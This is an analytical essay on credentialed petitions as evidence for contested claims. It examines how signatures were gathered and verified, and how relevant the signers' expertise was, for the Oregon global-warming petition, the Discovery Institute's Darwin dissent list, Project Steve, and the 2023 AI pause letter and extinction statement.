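# Petitions of credentialed signatories as evidence for contested claims

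## What are these lists, and what were they meant to prove?

A credentialed petition is a public statement that relies on its signatories' degrees, posts or reputations to persuade readers. Whereas an ordinary petition shows how many citizens support a cause, with every name counting equally, the organizers of a credentialed petition present the names as testimony from people trained to judge a matter that most readers cannot judge for themselves. Campaigners have used such petitions in disputes over global warming, evolution and, more recently, the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

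Five examples are the Oregon Petition on global warming (1998), the Discovery Institute's "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" (2001), the parody Project Steve (2003), and two AI statements from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter (the pause letter) asked for a halt in training, and the Center for AI Safety's single-sentence statement (the CAIS statement) addressed the risk of extinction.

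### The Oregon Petition

In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto, Japan, agreed on a treaty to limit emissions of greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide. The United States had not yet decided whether to join. Arthur Robinson, a protein chemist who opposed the treaty, campaigned from the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private laboratory he had founded in 1980. According to Willamette Week's *Hot Air*, he used the institute in 1998 to mass-mail his own report on global warming to scientists, and had more than 15,000 signatures within weeks.

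Each packet held a reply card with the petition on it, a covering letter, a review of climate research and an opinion article from The Wall Street Journal. Signers urged the US government to reject the Kyoto treaty and denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from human emissions.

The covering letter came from Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of both Rockefeller University and the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body. He put both former titles under his name. In the text that Jagt (1998) posted to an online discussion group that April as *Global Warming Petition Project*, Seitz calls the treaty's ideas flawed, offers extra cards for colleagues, and says these particular signatures matter because America needs to hear from "citizens who have the training necessary to evaluate the relevant data". Robinson, Zachary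 Robinson and the astrophysicists Sallie Baliunas and Willie Soon wrote the accompanying review. They concluded that rising carbon dioxide had done no harm to weather, climate or temperature, and had made plants grow faster.

The review closely resembled an article from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the Academy's own journal, and came with a letter from a past president of the Academy. Researchers contacted the Academy, some suspecting a trick, and its governing Council responded publicly on 20 April 1998. The Council of the National Academy of Sciences (1998) said that the Academy had no connection with the petition, and that neither the *Proceedings* nor any other peer-reviewed journal had published the review. It added that the petition did not reflect the Academy's expert reports, and cited a 1991–92 study that had found the threat from greenhouse warming serious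 enough to merit prompt responses. Of the seventeen Council members listed under the statement, one abstained and one could not take part.

Robinson replied in the journal *Science* that he had copied the *Proceedings* format only because scientists like to read it, and had not meant to fool anyone about where the paper came from. Raymond Pierrehumbert, then an atmospheric scientist at the University of Chicago, told the journal that the design was deceptive. Seitz conceded to *Vanity Fair* in 2006 that copying the format had been stupid, but he kept citing the petition as proof that scientists had reached no consensus on global warming.

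Whatever Robinson intended, the layout makes the signatures harder to interpret. The packet used Seitz's credentials, and arguably the Academy's, to persuade recipients, whose own credentials were then used to persuade the public. Nobody can now say how many people returned the card because of the argument and how many because Seitz had signed the letter.

Opponents of the treaty used the signatures at once. On 9 April the Global Climate Coalition's *Climate Watch* (1998), an industry group's newsletter, reported that more than 15,000 scientists had signed. In May Capitalism Magazine's *More Than 15,000 Scientists Protest Kyoto Accord* (1998) added that two-thirds of them held advanced degrees. The 11 May issue of *Climate Watch* put the count at more than 17,000 and blamed activists for persuading the Academy to criticise the review's format.

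Robinson's institute sent out a second packet in October 2007. The climate scientists behind the blog RealClimate soon heard of it from colleagues, and their *Oregon Institute of Science and Malarkey* (2007) mentions engineers, biologists, computer scientists and geologists among the recipients. According to Whittenberger's *Misleading by Petition*, Robinson took a sample of people from the mailing list of *American Men and Women of Science*, a biographical directory, and sent them a card, a return envelope, Seitz's letter and a new review, now twelve pages long. Recipients could pass packets on to colleagues. Anyone else could request one through the project's website, and these requests produced about five per cent of the returned cards. Signers needed at least a bachelor's degree in a field the organisers considered appropriate, which included engineering, medicine and mathematics. By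 2008 the list had 31,072 names. The later total, which the critical blog Scholars and Rogues compares with the membership of professional societies, is 31,487.

The organisers sought signatures from scientists in many fields because, they argue in the Global Warming Petition Project's *Summary of Peer-Reviewed Research*, a page from the campaign's website, most scientists have a mental model that covers many disciplines. They add that a scientist who wants to understand an unfamiliar subject often starts with a review article, which is why they included a twelve-page review in the envelope. This is a fair description of how scientists read outside their field, but a scientist would normally choose which review to read, and this one was written by the people collecting the signatures.

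Robinson opposed a treaty in 1998, but by the second round, ten years later, he was disputing the claim that scientists agreed about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had issued a series of consensus reports in 2007 and shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* describes a thinly attended press briefing in 2008 at which Robinson offered more than 30,000 signatures as evidence that the IPCC had not settled the issue. He accepted that the Earth was warming but disputed that carbon dioxide was the cause.

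### Two lists about evolution

The Discovery Institute is a think tank in Seattle that promotes intelligent design, the view that some features of living things point to a designer. In 2001 American public television broadcast the series *Evolution*. By the Institute's account, the series' promoters claimed that "virtually every scientist in the world believes the theory to be true". In October and November of that year the Institute responded with advertisements in The New York Review of Books, The New Republic and The Weekly Standard. The advertisements were headed "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" and contained about a hundred names and two sentences of scepticism about whether random mutation and natural selection can explain the complexity of life.

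The Institute never closed the list. It reported 300 signers in 2004, more than 600 in 2006 (by which time the list included scientists outside the United States) and more than 700 in 2007. In 2019 the total passed 1,000, and a program officer gave the figure as 1,043 in The College Fix's *More than 1,000 scientists sign 'dissent from Darwinism' statement*. Signers must hold either a doctorate in a natural science, mathematics, engineering or computer science, or a medical degree and a professorship of medicine. This is much stricter than the Oregon Petition's requirement of a bachelor's degree, though the range of fields is nearly as wide. The Institute says that signing does not imply support for intelligent design.

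The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, responded with a joke petition called Project Steve, which it announced on 16 February 2003 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Denver. To sign, a scientist had to endorse a statement supporting evolution and be named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie, Esteban or Istvan. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had died the year before.

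Project Steve is a counter-list, a petition gathered to answer another petition. Glenn Branch, writing in NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025), calls it a parody of a long creationist tradition of amassing doubters. NCSE hoped for 100 Steves and had them in about ten days. More than 200 had signed within the first month, and the news then spread largely by word of mouth. The thousandth, in February 2009, was Steven Darwin, a professor of ecology and evolutionary biology. NCSE added number 1,500 on 12 February 2025, and the list stood at 1,514 in August 2026. NCSE said from the start that it did not want people to think the longer list decides a scientific question.

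### The AI statements of 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute collected signatures through a form on its website and required no degree. Early signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures.

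Of these lists, the pause letter fits the pattern least well. Its organisers were making a demand of a handful of companies and had no rival account of expert opinion to rebut. Most of its 30,000 names simply added to the total, as they would on an ordinary petition. If it counts as a credentialed petition, that is because of the researchers near the top of the list.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It makes no demand of any company and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at launch, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yann LeCun, who had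 shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, though none of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their own companies' work.

The Center for AI Safety did not require a degree to sign its *Statement on AI Risk* either. Each signer is labelled as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and the latter include Bill Gates, a member of Congress and a professor of climate science. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. That method suits a list of a few hundred prominent people but would have been difficult to use for the tens of thousands who signed the Oregon Petition or the pause letter.

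The Center wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from advanced AI, and that a short statement might remove that obstacle. The statement was meant more to help people speak up than to rebut opponents.

### Existence, prevalence and truth

People cite these lists to support three different conclusions. The first, an existence claim, is that at least some qualified people hold a view. The second, a prevalence claim, is that a certain share of qualified people hold it, such as most of them or a tenth. The third is that the view itself is true, which does not depend on who holds it.

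A short list can establish an existence claim, provided the signers are real, qualified, and actually hold the view. The length of a list cannot establish a prevalence claim by itself, because the list leaves out everyone who read the text and declined to sign, and everyone who never saw it. Going from prevalence to truth also requires a reason to think that people with this training tend to get this kind of question right. There often is such a reason. Agreement among a large majority of the specialists who study a question is evidence about the answer, and for most readers on most questions it is the best evidence they will get. But a petition doesn't measure whether such a majority exists, so that has to be established by some other measurement of opinion.

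A list of sceptical scientists can show that such scientists exist, but what that refutes depends on what the other side has claimed. The Discovery Institute described its advertisements as a rebuttal of the claim that "no reputable scientists are skeptical of Darwinism", which one reputable sceptic would refute. The Institute also presented its list as an answer to the television promoters' claim that virtually every scientist accepts evolution. A hundred sceptics do not refute that claim, because "virtually" already allows for exceptions.

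The same thing happens in the climate case. Whittenberger points out that if "consensus" means unanimity, Robinson's petition does refute the consensus on global warming, but that everyone knew scientists were not unanimous before the petition drive began. Janet Raloff, who covered the briefing for Science News, similarly wrote that Robinson was right that the IPCC's statements do not represent the views of all scientists, but that she had never thought they did. Robinson's critics could grant him the existence claim because it did not weaken their own position.

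Showing that a view has some credentialed supporters can be useful. If people who hold the view keep quiet because each believes that he or she is nearly alone, a public list can show them that others agree and make them more willing to speak. The Center for AI Safety had this in mind when it wrote of creating "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their concern and know that the others know it too. Supporters of the Dissent list say something similar. David Klinghoffer, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, wrote in remarks quoted by The College Fix that the signers had all risked their careers or reputations. The biochemist Michael Behe, who signed, told the outlet he hoped the list might open some minds. A petition can reasonably aim to break a silence, and it can succeed even if the view is uncommon or incorrect.

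An appeal to silence can also be used to claim much more than that some dissenters exist. David Dewitt, a biologist at Liberty University who signed the Dissent list, told The College Fix that more scientists doubt Darwinism than will admit it, because they fear the consequences. If he is right, the thousand names represent a larger number of hidden doubters. The same may be true of any unpopular opinion, but a list cannot show it, because the list would be short whether the doubters were hiding or there were hardly any. An anonymous survey could distinguish between the two.

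### How modest aims grew

William Dembski, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, stated the modest aim clearly in March 2003. Replying to Project Steve, he said that nobody had ever questioned whether a considerable majority of scientists accept a naturalistic account of evolution, and that the interesting question was whether any serious scientists reject it. Dembski thus conceded the majority view and claimed only that serious dissenters exist.

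Yet the Institute was already using the list to support a larger claim. In 2002 Stephen Meyer, the founder of its Center for Science and Culture, presented the list to the Ohio Board of Education as a sign of genuine controversy over Darwinian evolution. At hearings on the Kansas school curriculum in 2005, he cited it to argue that there was "significant scientific dissent from Darwinism" that students should learn about. "Significant" implies that the dissent is common but gives no number. Almost every established theory has a few credentialed doubters, and no school board could make room for all of them, so the case for teaching the dissent depends on the claim that there is a good deal of it. Dembski had given up that claim two years earlier.

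The Oregon Petition had a more ambitious purpose from the start of its second round, when Robinson's website announced that it would show that claims of "settled science" and overwhelming consensus were wrong. He then went further, arguing that if American scientists had any consensus, the number of signers showed that it was against the idea of human-caused warming. No other organiser of these five documents made so strong a claim about how widely a view was held. Whittenberger objects that Robinson reported how many cards came back, but never how many he had sent or how many people had written back to disagree. Without those figures, we can't tell from the signatures whether the signers held a minority or a majority view.

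Robinson's allies also overstated what the signers had agreed to. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, had run radio advertisements telling listeners that thousands of scientists saw no solid evidence of a global warming problem. When the journalist John Judis called this false, the group cited the petition's 17,000 signatures in its reply, *Global Warming Petition Project (Letter to the Editor)*. But the signers had denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophe, which a person can do while believing that warming is a problem.

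The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made both a modest claim and a larger one about its statement on the same day. On the page that carries the statement, the Center speaks of opening up discussion and of a "growing number" of concerned experts, a mild claim about a trend. In its press release, under a headline about top AI scientists putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", it described the signers as a historic coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" from future AI as one of the world's most important problems. "Establishing" could mean only putting the issue on the public agenda, which several hundred eminent names can do. Most readers would probably take it to mean that the signatures had shown the risk to be real and large, which no number of signatures can do by itself. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was more direct in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, telling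 the Australian broadcaster ABC that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction", a claim that needs arguments about AI to support it.

NCSE also draws an inference from the length of its list, although it has warned against settling science that way. About one American in a hundred has a name that qualifies, so NCSE reasons from its 1,500 Steves that at least 150,000 scientists would be willing to sign. It shows how it reached this figure, but it still estimates only the number of willing scientists, not their share of all scientists.

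### Four tests for one form of evidence

These documents can be compared even though their claims are not equally well supported. The evidence that human emissions are warming the planet, and that living things share a common ancestry, is very strong and does not depend on any petition. The claim that AI poses an extinction risk is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and informed people still disagree about it. How well a petition was run does not settle whether its claim is true. All five documents use the same form of evidence, and the same questions apply to it whichever side is using it.

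Four tests do most of the work:

- **Verification:** do the signers exist, hold the credentials stated, and stand by their signatures?
- **Field relevance:** how closely do the signers' training and research bear on the claim they signed?
- **Wording:** what does the text commit a signer to, and what does it leave open?
- **Base population:** how many people met the list's own conditions for signing, whether or not anyone asked them?

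Existence and prevalence claims both require adequate verification, field relevance and wording, but only prevalence claims also depend on the base population.

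## Are the signatures real, and do the signers stand by them?

Verification can establish whether a person named on a petition exists, signed it, holds the stated degree or post, and still agrees with it. A directory can usually confirm that the person exists, and a university or employer can confirm the credential. Only the signer can confirm the signature, and finding out whether they have changed their mind requires asking again later. A name can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when his name appeared on the pause letter in March 2023, but he had not signed it.

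Signatures are easier to verify on ballot petitions than on petitions of scientists. Under a Colorado statute reproduced by CounselStack, a signature counts only if the signer's name and address appear on the state's master voting list, and the secretary of state examines a random sample in which every signature has an equal chance of inclusion. There is no master list of scientists, so the organisers of a credentialed petition have to devise their own checks, and they have an interest in the result.

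### Prank names on the Oregon Petition

Soon after the Oregon Petition appeared in 1998, environmental groups questioned dozens of its 15,000 names. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998), an Associated Press report, mentions Perry S. Mason, Michael J. Fox, Robert C. Byrd and John C. Grisham, who shared their names with a fictional lawyer, an actor, a senator and a novelist. The list also included a "Dr. Geri Halliwell" and a "Dr. Halliwell", the name of a Spice Girls singer. A fuller text of the Associated Press report, quoted by Media Matters (2006), adds the names of three army surgeons from the television comedy M\*A\*S\*H.

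Robinson blamed pranksters. He agreed that the card in Halliwell's name, which described her as living in Boston with a degree in microbiology, was a fake. He also acknowledged that he had made little attempt to check credentials, and said that with thousands of signatures arriving there was "no way of filtering out a fake".

Catching every false name would have been expensive, but he could have estimated how many there were by checking a random sample, as Colorado does. If one signature in a hundred were false, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one false name about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The institute had just posted thousands of packets, so it could have afforded to contact 300 people. If all 300 had confirmed their signatures, he could have answered the jokes about the Spice Girls with good evidence that false names were rare.

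Some of the odd names were genuine. In its *Explanation* (2007), which a blogger reposted that year, the project said that Robert Byrd and Perry Mason, who had a PhD in chemistry, were real signers. It had removed Halliwell's name, which it attributed to "enviro pranksters". In May 2008, Robinson gave a different account, saying that a 15-year-old girl had admitted using the singer's name instead of her own, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spicing up the global warming debate again* (2008). Myanna Lahsen, a University of Colorado researcher, wrote in a 2005 paper cited in Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* that critics had planted the bogus names to show that nobody could verify the signers. There were at least two Halliwell entries, so more than one of these stories may be true.

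If Lahsen is right, the critics were testing Robinson's procedure. They showed that an outsider could get a false name onto the list, but not that many people had done so. A few dozen doubtful names among 15,000 hardly affect the claim that some scientists agreed with Robinson.

### The 95 per cent figure

The project's *Explanation* reported that 17,800 of the petition's 19,700 signatures, or about 90 per cent, had been verified. Accounts of the petition often give the figure as 95 per cent, which the *Explanation* reported only for signers with a PhD. The project called the verification independent but did not say who had done it or what they had checked.

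The project cannot have confirmed a science degree for every signer it called "verified." By its own count, about 2,400 of the 19,700 signers had trained outside science or had not given a field, which leaves at most 17,300 known to have trained in science. If the project had verified 17,800 names, at least 500 of them must have been among the 2,400. "Verified" may have meant only that a real person had sent in the card.

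Accounts of the second round, in 2007 and 2008, also conflict. On the project's website, the organisers said they had checked identities and credentials and thrown out invalid cards, although, as Whittenberger notes, they did not describe how. Science News reported that nobody had verified the signers' claimed training or asked whether they still worked in the field. Robinson conceded in May 2008 that about 1,000 of some 32,000 names were under inquiry, including duplicates and scientists who had died. About three per cent is a tolerable error rate for a mailing of this size, and the inquiry suggests that someone was reviewing the cards.

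Readers cannot easily check the signatures themselves, because the published list gives names without employers and often without middle initials. In 2017 the Reno News & Review tried to trace a sample of the signers from Nevada. It chose unusual names to avoid confusing one person with another; common names would have been almost impossible to trace. It found a geologist, an orthopaedic surgeon and a mechanical engineer, among others, and established that two chemists and a mining engineer had died. It could say only that Peter J. Giddings "may be" the television weathercaster Pete Giddings.

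Larry Joe Garside, a geologist who had taught at the University of Nevada, Reno, told the newspaper in 2011 that he was not sure he would sign again. He still doubted whether scientists had all the information on causes, but he no longer doubted the warming. The organisers keep signers like him on the list indefinitely. PolitiFact likewise noted that the names are not "currently confirmed signatories", since the petition has been circulating since 1998. A signature is good evidence of what someone thought when they signed, and the oldest of these signatures are now 28 years old.

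### What Scientific American found when it asked

In 2001 the magazine Scientific American contacted some of the signers. About 1,400 people on the list claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and the magazine drew 30 of them at random and looked for them in various databases. It found 26. Snopes reproduces what happened next:

| Outcome | Signers |
|---|---|
| Still agreed with the petition | 11 |
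| Would not sign it today | 6 |
| Did not remember any such petition | 3 |
| Had died | 1 |
| Did not answer repeated messages | 5 |
| Could not be identified | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

Of the eleven who still agreed, one was an active climate researcher and two others had relevant expertise. The other eight had signed based on an informal evaluation.

The petition did fairly well on whether its signers exist. The magazine found 26 of 30, and the other four may have been real people whom the databases did not cover. The petition did worse on whether signers stood by their signatures. Of the 20 who gave an answer, only 11 still agreed with it about three years after the first mailing. Six would no longer sign, but they evidently had signed, so their signatures were authentic but out of date. The three who remembered no petition may have forgotten filling in a card in 1998, or someone else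 may have filled it in for them.

The magazine, "crudely extrapolating", estimated that the petition's supporters included a core of about 200 climate researchers, which it called a respectable number but a small fraction of the field. The estimate rests on the three people with relevant expertise. Three out of 26, scaled up to 1,400, gives about 162. Reaching 200 requires leaving out the five who never answered, which makes the proportion three out of 21.

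With only three relevant experts in the sample, chance matters more than the choice of denominator. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 2.4 to 30.2 per cent. If 2.4 per cent of signers were relevant experts, a sample of 26 would contain three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If 30.2 per cent were, it would contain three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Among 1,400 signers, the interval corresponds to between about 34 and about 420 relevant experts.

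If "climate researcher" means someone actively doing climate research, the sample contained only one. The same calculation gives a central estimate of 54 climate researchers, with a range from 1 to about 275. Neither range accounts for possible differences between the people who ignored the magazine's messages and those who replied.

So the figure of 200 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two, and anyone who quotes it should also quote the word "crudely". The check is still the best evidence about the Oregon signatures, because the magazine chose its sample at random and asked people directly. It confirmed that the petition had some supporters with relevant qualifications, and it gave good reason to think that a sizeable share of the best-qualified signers no longer stood behind it.

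### Degrees and employers on the evolution lists

The Discovery Institute prints an institution beside each name on its Dissent list, so outsiders can check the affiliation. Its degree requirement is only as reliable as its checks on signers' degrees. Critics have mostly questioned the affiliations rather than the degrees. The British Centre for Science Education, a group opposed to creationism, examined 34 British or British-trained signers and raised doubts about their claimed affiliations and their expertise.

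Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, and Glenn Branch of NCSE accuse the Discovery Institute of deliberately choosing the most prestigious affiliation available for each signer, whether or not it was current. The list placed Raymond Bohlin at the University of Texas at Dallas, Fazale Rana at Ohio University, and Jonathan Wells at the University of California, Berkeley. Each had earned a doctorate at the university listed but had since left. Bohlin worked for Probe Ministries and Rana for Reasons to Believe, both Christian ministries, and Wells worked for the Discovery Institute itself. Forrest and Branch add that the list showed former department heads under their old titles and visiting scholars under the institutions they had visited.

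Branch works for the organisation behind the rival list, but anyone can check these examples. The Institute has a reasonable defence, since it asks signers for a doctorate and the university that awarded the doctorate is the right place to confirm it. But academics normally sign with their current employer, so most readers who see "Berkeley" after a name will assume that the person works there. In Wells's case, they would not learn that he was on the staff of the organisation collecting the signatures. His degree is real, but readers might well give his signature less weight if they knew who employed him.

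Early editions gave a misleading affiliation for Richard Sternberg. They placed him at the Smithsonian Institution's National Museum of Natural History, where he was an unpaid research associate and never on staff. Later editions name the universities where he studied.

The Institute also describes one signer, the chemist Henry Schaefer, as a five-time nominee for the Nobel Prize. The Nobel committees keep nominations secret for fifty years, so outsiders cannot check this. It would not mean much even if true, since the committees receive some 250 to 300 nominations per prize each year.

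At least one signer has disowned the list. Robert Davidson, a retired professor at the University of Washington's medical school, said he was shocked to find the Institute calling evolution a "theory in crisis" and felt misled about what he had joined.

To sign Project Steve, scientists e-mail Branch their name, the discipline of their degree, the institution that awarded it, and their present employer, according to NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*. Asking for both the degree-granting institution and the employer avoids the ambiguity in the Dissent list. NCSE states that the signers' degrees and institutions are "as represented" and that all of them agreed to the use of their names, but it does not explain how it confirms this. It seems to rely a good deal on trust. For example, when a couple of people signed whose first name was not Steve, NCSE accepted their assurance that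 they went by their middle name.

Trusting the signers is probably good enough here, because the names are easy to trace. Someone who signed falsely as a Steve at a named university could be exposed by anyone there who read the list. Both evolution lists give enough detail that the mathematician David Bailey could sort the signers of each by field in 2012. Nobody could do that with the Oregon list, which gives only names.

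### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published names on the pause letter before it had properly checked them. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on The Guardian, reported that the first 1,800 or so signatures included those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and of LeCun, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

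Two other false names, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, mattered more. Both were near the top of the list before journalists were free to report on the letter. Altman's signature would have been startling, given what the letter asked of OpenAI. When Pirate Wires asked the Institute about it for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, one of the Institute's officers, replied that both signatures were fake and that the Institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared on the letter again.

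The Institute later posted a notice saying that it was still collecting signatures but would not display new ones until its vetting caught up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed and that vetting was still going on. The Institute knew how to check signatures thoroughly, since its signatories page for an earlier AI letter (Future of Life Institute, 2016) describes e-mail verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It would very likely have caught the false Xi signature if it had finished those steps before publishing any names.

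A false name does more damage to a petition that relies on eminent signers than to one that relies on numbers. Robinson relied on numbers, so one invented microbiologist in Boston embarrassed him slightly but made up only one of 15,000 signatures. The pause letter relied on a few dozen eminent people. A single false name among them could mislead readers about a whole company's position, and LeCun's denial gave reporters a reason to doubt the other signatures.

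### Slower checks on the CAIS statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took more care and drew the opposite complaint. Before launch, it built a check that required signers to confirm through their work e-mail. Someone who can answer e-mail at a university or company address almost certainly works there, so one message checks identity, employment and consent.

Soon after the launch, a supporter complained on an online forum that new signatures were not appearing, including those of people he had asked to sign. One person told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. The supporter argued that the delay defeated part of the statement's purpose, because an academic worried about AI would gain more from learning which colleagues had signed than from seeing Hinton's name.

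Someone helping the organisers replied that the team was working around the clock and explained the delay. Some signers had overlooked the confirmation e-mail, so the team had made it more conspicuous. Some submissions came from addresses that might not belong to the person named. The organisers also had to decide who met their "bar" for publication, since they thought the statement would carry more authority if every name met it. The supporter accepted that checking takes work, but thought the organisers should have recruited volunteers for the first rush, before public attention faded.

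The pause letter had shown the problems with publishing first and checking afterwards, so a delay of some days seems reasonable. The notability bar, however, has nothing to do with authenticity. A real professor or engineer could sign, confirm by e-mail and still be left off the list. The length of the published list therefore depends on whom the organisers considered notable as well as how many people agreed, and a missing name does not prove that the person refused to sign.

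If an organiser ran all of these checks on every name, they would have to confirm that Perry Mason, the chemist on the Oregon list, existed, had earned his PhD, had signed the card and still agreed with it. Readers would then know that a real chemist endorsed the petition, but not whether he had ever studied the climate, which of the petition's several assertions had persuaded him to sign, or how many other chemists had opened the same envelope and thrown the card away.

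## Do the signers know the field?

A PhD in chemistry, like Perry Mason's, may or may not help someone judge a claim about the climate. Readers can assess how relevant a signer's expertise is from their degree, current post, or publications on the disputed question. Degrees are the easiest to check, but the signer may have left the subject decades ago. A current post is better evidence of what someone works on now. Publications are the most direct evidence, but they take by far the longest to collect.

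The same person can meet one of these measures and fail another. Willie Soon, who helped write the review in the Oregon packet, has a doctorate in aerospace engineering, worked as an astrophysicist, and has published papers on the Sun's influence on climate. James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress brought global warming to wide public attention, trained in physics and astronomy. A count of climate degrees would leave out both men.

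### Thirty-nine climatologists

The bachelor's degree that the Oregon Petition required could be in food science, entomology, metallurgy or electrical engineering, according to the list of approved fields reproduced in Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt*. By the project's own figures, 12,715 of the 31,487 signers (40 per cent) had a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, 7,157 had a master's, 9,029 had a PhD, and 2,586 were doctors or vets. It sorted them by discipline as follows:

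| Discipline | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and general science | 10,102 | 32% |
| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 | 18% |
| Chemistry | 4,822 | 15% |
| Atmospheric, environmental and Earth sciences | 3,805 | 12% |
| Medicine | 3,046 | 10% |
| Biochemistry, biology and agriculture | 2,965 | 9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 935 | 3% |

The organisers put 3,805 signers under atmospheric, environmental and Earth sciences, but that group includes astronomers and foresters. Only 39 signers, about one in 800, gave their field as climatology. Skeptical Science also counts 152 atmospheric scientists and 341 meteorologists. Together these three groups make up at most 532 people, or 1.7 per cent of the list. Most meteorologists forecast the weather, which takes different knowledge from explaining a century of warming.

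Critics often quote the figure of 39, which is a little unfair because many climate scientists, including Hansen, came to the subject from physics. Some of the 5,812 signers in physics and aerospace may therefore have worked on climate. The list doesn't name employers, so nobody can use it to count how many signers currently work in the field. The best evidence is Scientific American's small sample, which suggests that active climate researchers were rare even among signers with climate-related doctorates.

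Nearly all of the signatures came from people outside climatology. This doesn't show that climatologists were less sceptical than engineers, since there are far fewer climatologists to begin with. The 39 climatologists who signed are enough to support the claim that some experts in the field are sceptical, and the other 31,448 names add little to it.

### Biologists on the evolution lists

Kenneth Chang, a reporter for The New York Times, looked into both evolution lists in February 2006. By the Discovery Institute's account, only about a quarter of its 500 or so dissenters were biologists. The others included 76 chemists, 75 engineers, 63 physicists and 24 professors of medicine. At Chang's request, NCSE counted its Project Steve signers by field and found that 381, or 54 per cent, worked in biology. Adding medicine, forestry and agriculture raised the share to 61 per cent.

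Each organisation counted its own signers, so their definitions of "biologist" may have differed. David Bailey avoided this problem by applying one rule to both lists. He counted signers with a PhD or a professional position in a core field closely related to evolution, such as genetics, zoology, palaeontology or geology. NCSE quotes his results from April 2012, and he published a count from October 2022 in Science Meets Religion's *Dissenters from evolution* (2023).

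| List | Year | Names | In a core field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Steve | 2012 | 1,202 | 708 | 58.9% |
| Dissent from Darwinism | 2012 | 840 | 258 | 30.7% |
| Project Steve | 2022 | 1,486 | 815 | 55% |
| Dissent from Darwinism | 2022 | 1,187 | 334 | 28% |

Bailey's rule is fairly generous to the dissenters, since it counts biochemists and geophysicists, but the Steves were still about twice as likely to qualify. The share of signers who qualified fell on both lists between the two counts, perhaps because the organisers reached the specialists first. It fell even though Bailey had by then added virology, epidemiology and a few other subjects to the core fields. If nobody left either list, at most 107 of the 284 new Steves qualified (38 per cent), and at most 76 of the 347 new dissenters (22 per cent).

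The rule also required Bailey to exclude some of the most famous Steves, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Steven Weinberg and Steven Chu. NCSE had joked that its list contained "100% of eligible Nobel laureates", meaning Weinberg and Chu. Bailey was right to leave them out, because a physicist can have the exceptional ability that a Nobel Prize indicates without having studied how species form.

Even a signer with expertise in the right field may not have used it in deciding to sign. *Few Biologists but Many Evangelicals Sign Anti-Evolution Petition*, a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes Chang's interviews with some of the dissenters. One was a professor of cell biology at Southern Illinois University's medical school, whose degree and post would pass any of the tests above. He said, "Based on faith, I do believe in the creation account." Stanley Salthe, an atheist and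 a visiting scientist at Binghamton University, had signed "in irritation" with evolutionary biologists who he thought were suppressing competing ideas.

Most of the evangelical signers defended their doubts on scientific grounds, and a handful of interviews is too few to show how many were like the cell biologist. Some of the Steves probably signed out of loyalty or because they liked the joke. People who only sign a petition give no reasons, so a reader has to assume that their expertise influenced their decision.

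### Can any scientist judge a method?

Organisers whose signers come mostly from other fields, as Robinson's did, reply that any trained scientist can tell whether a specialist has made a good case. Philip Skell, a retired chemist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, made a similar point about evolution in 2005. In a passage quoted by Science Meets Religion, he wrote that scientists in various disciplines, including chemistry and biochemistry, knew many criticisms of the theory well. Peter Hadfield, a former correspondent for New Scientist, disagrees: "A Ph.D in metallurgy just makes you better at metallurgy."

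Hadfield goes too far. Outsiders do catch bad arithmetic, misused statistics and conclusions that don't follow. They are much less able to notice that a measurement is faulty or that a review has left something out.

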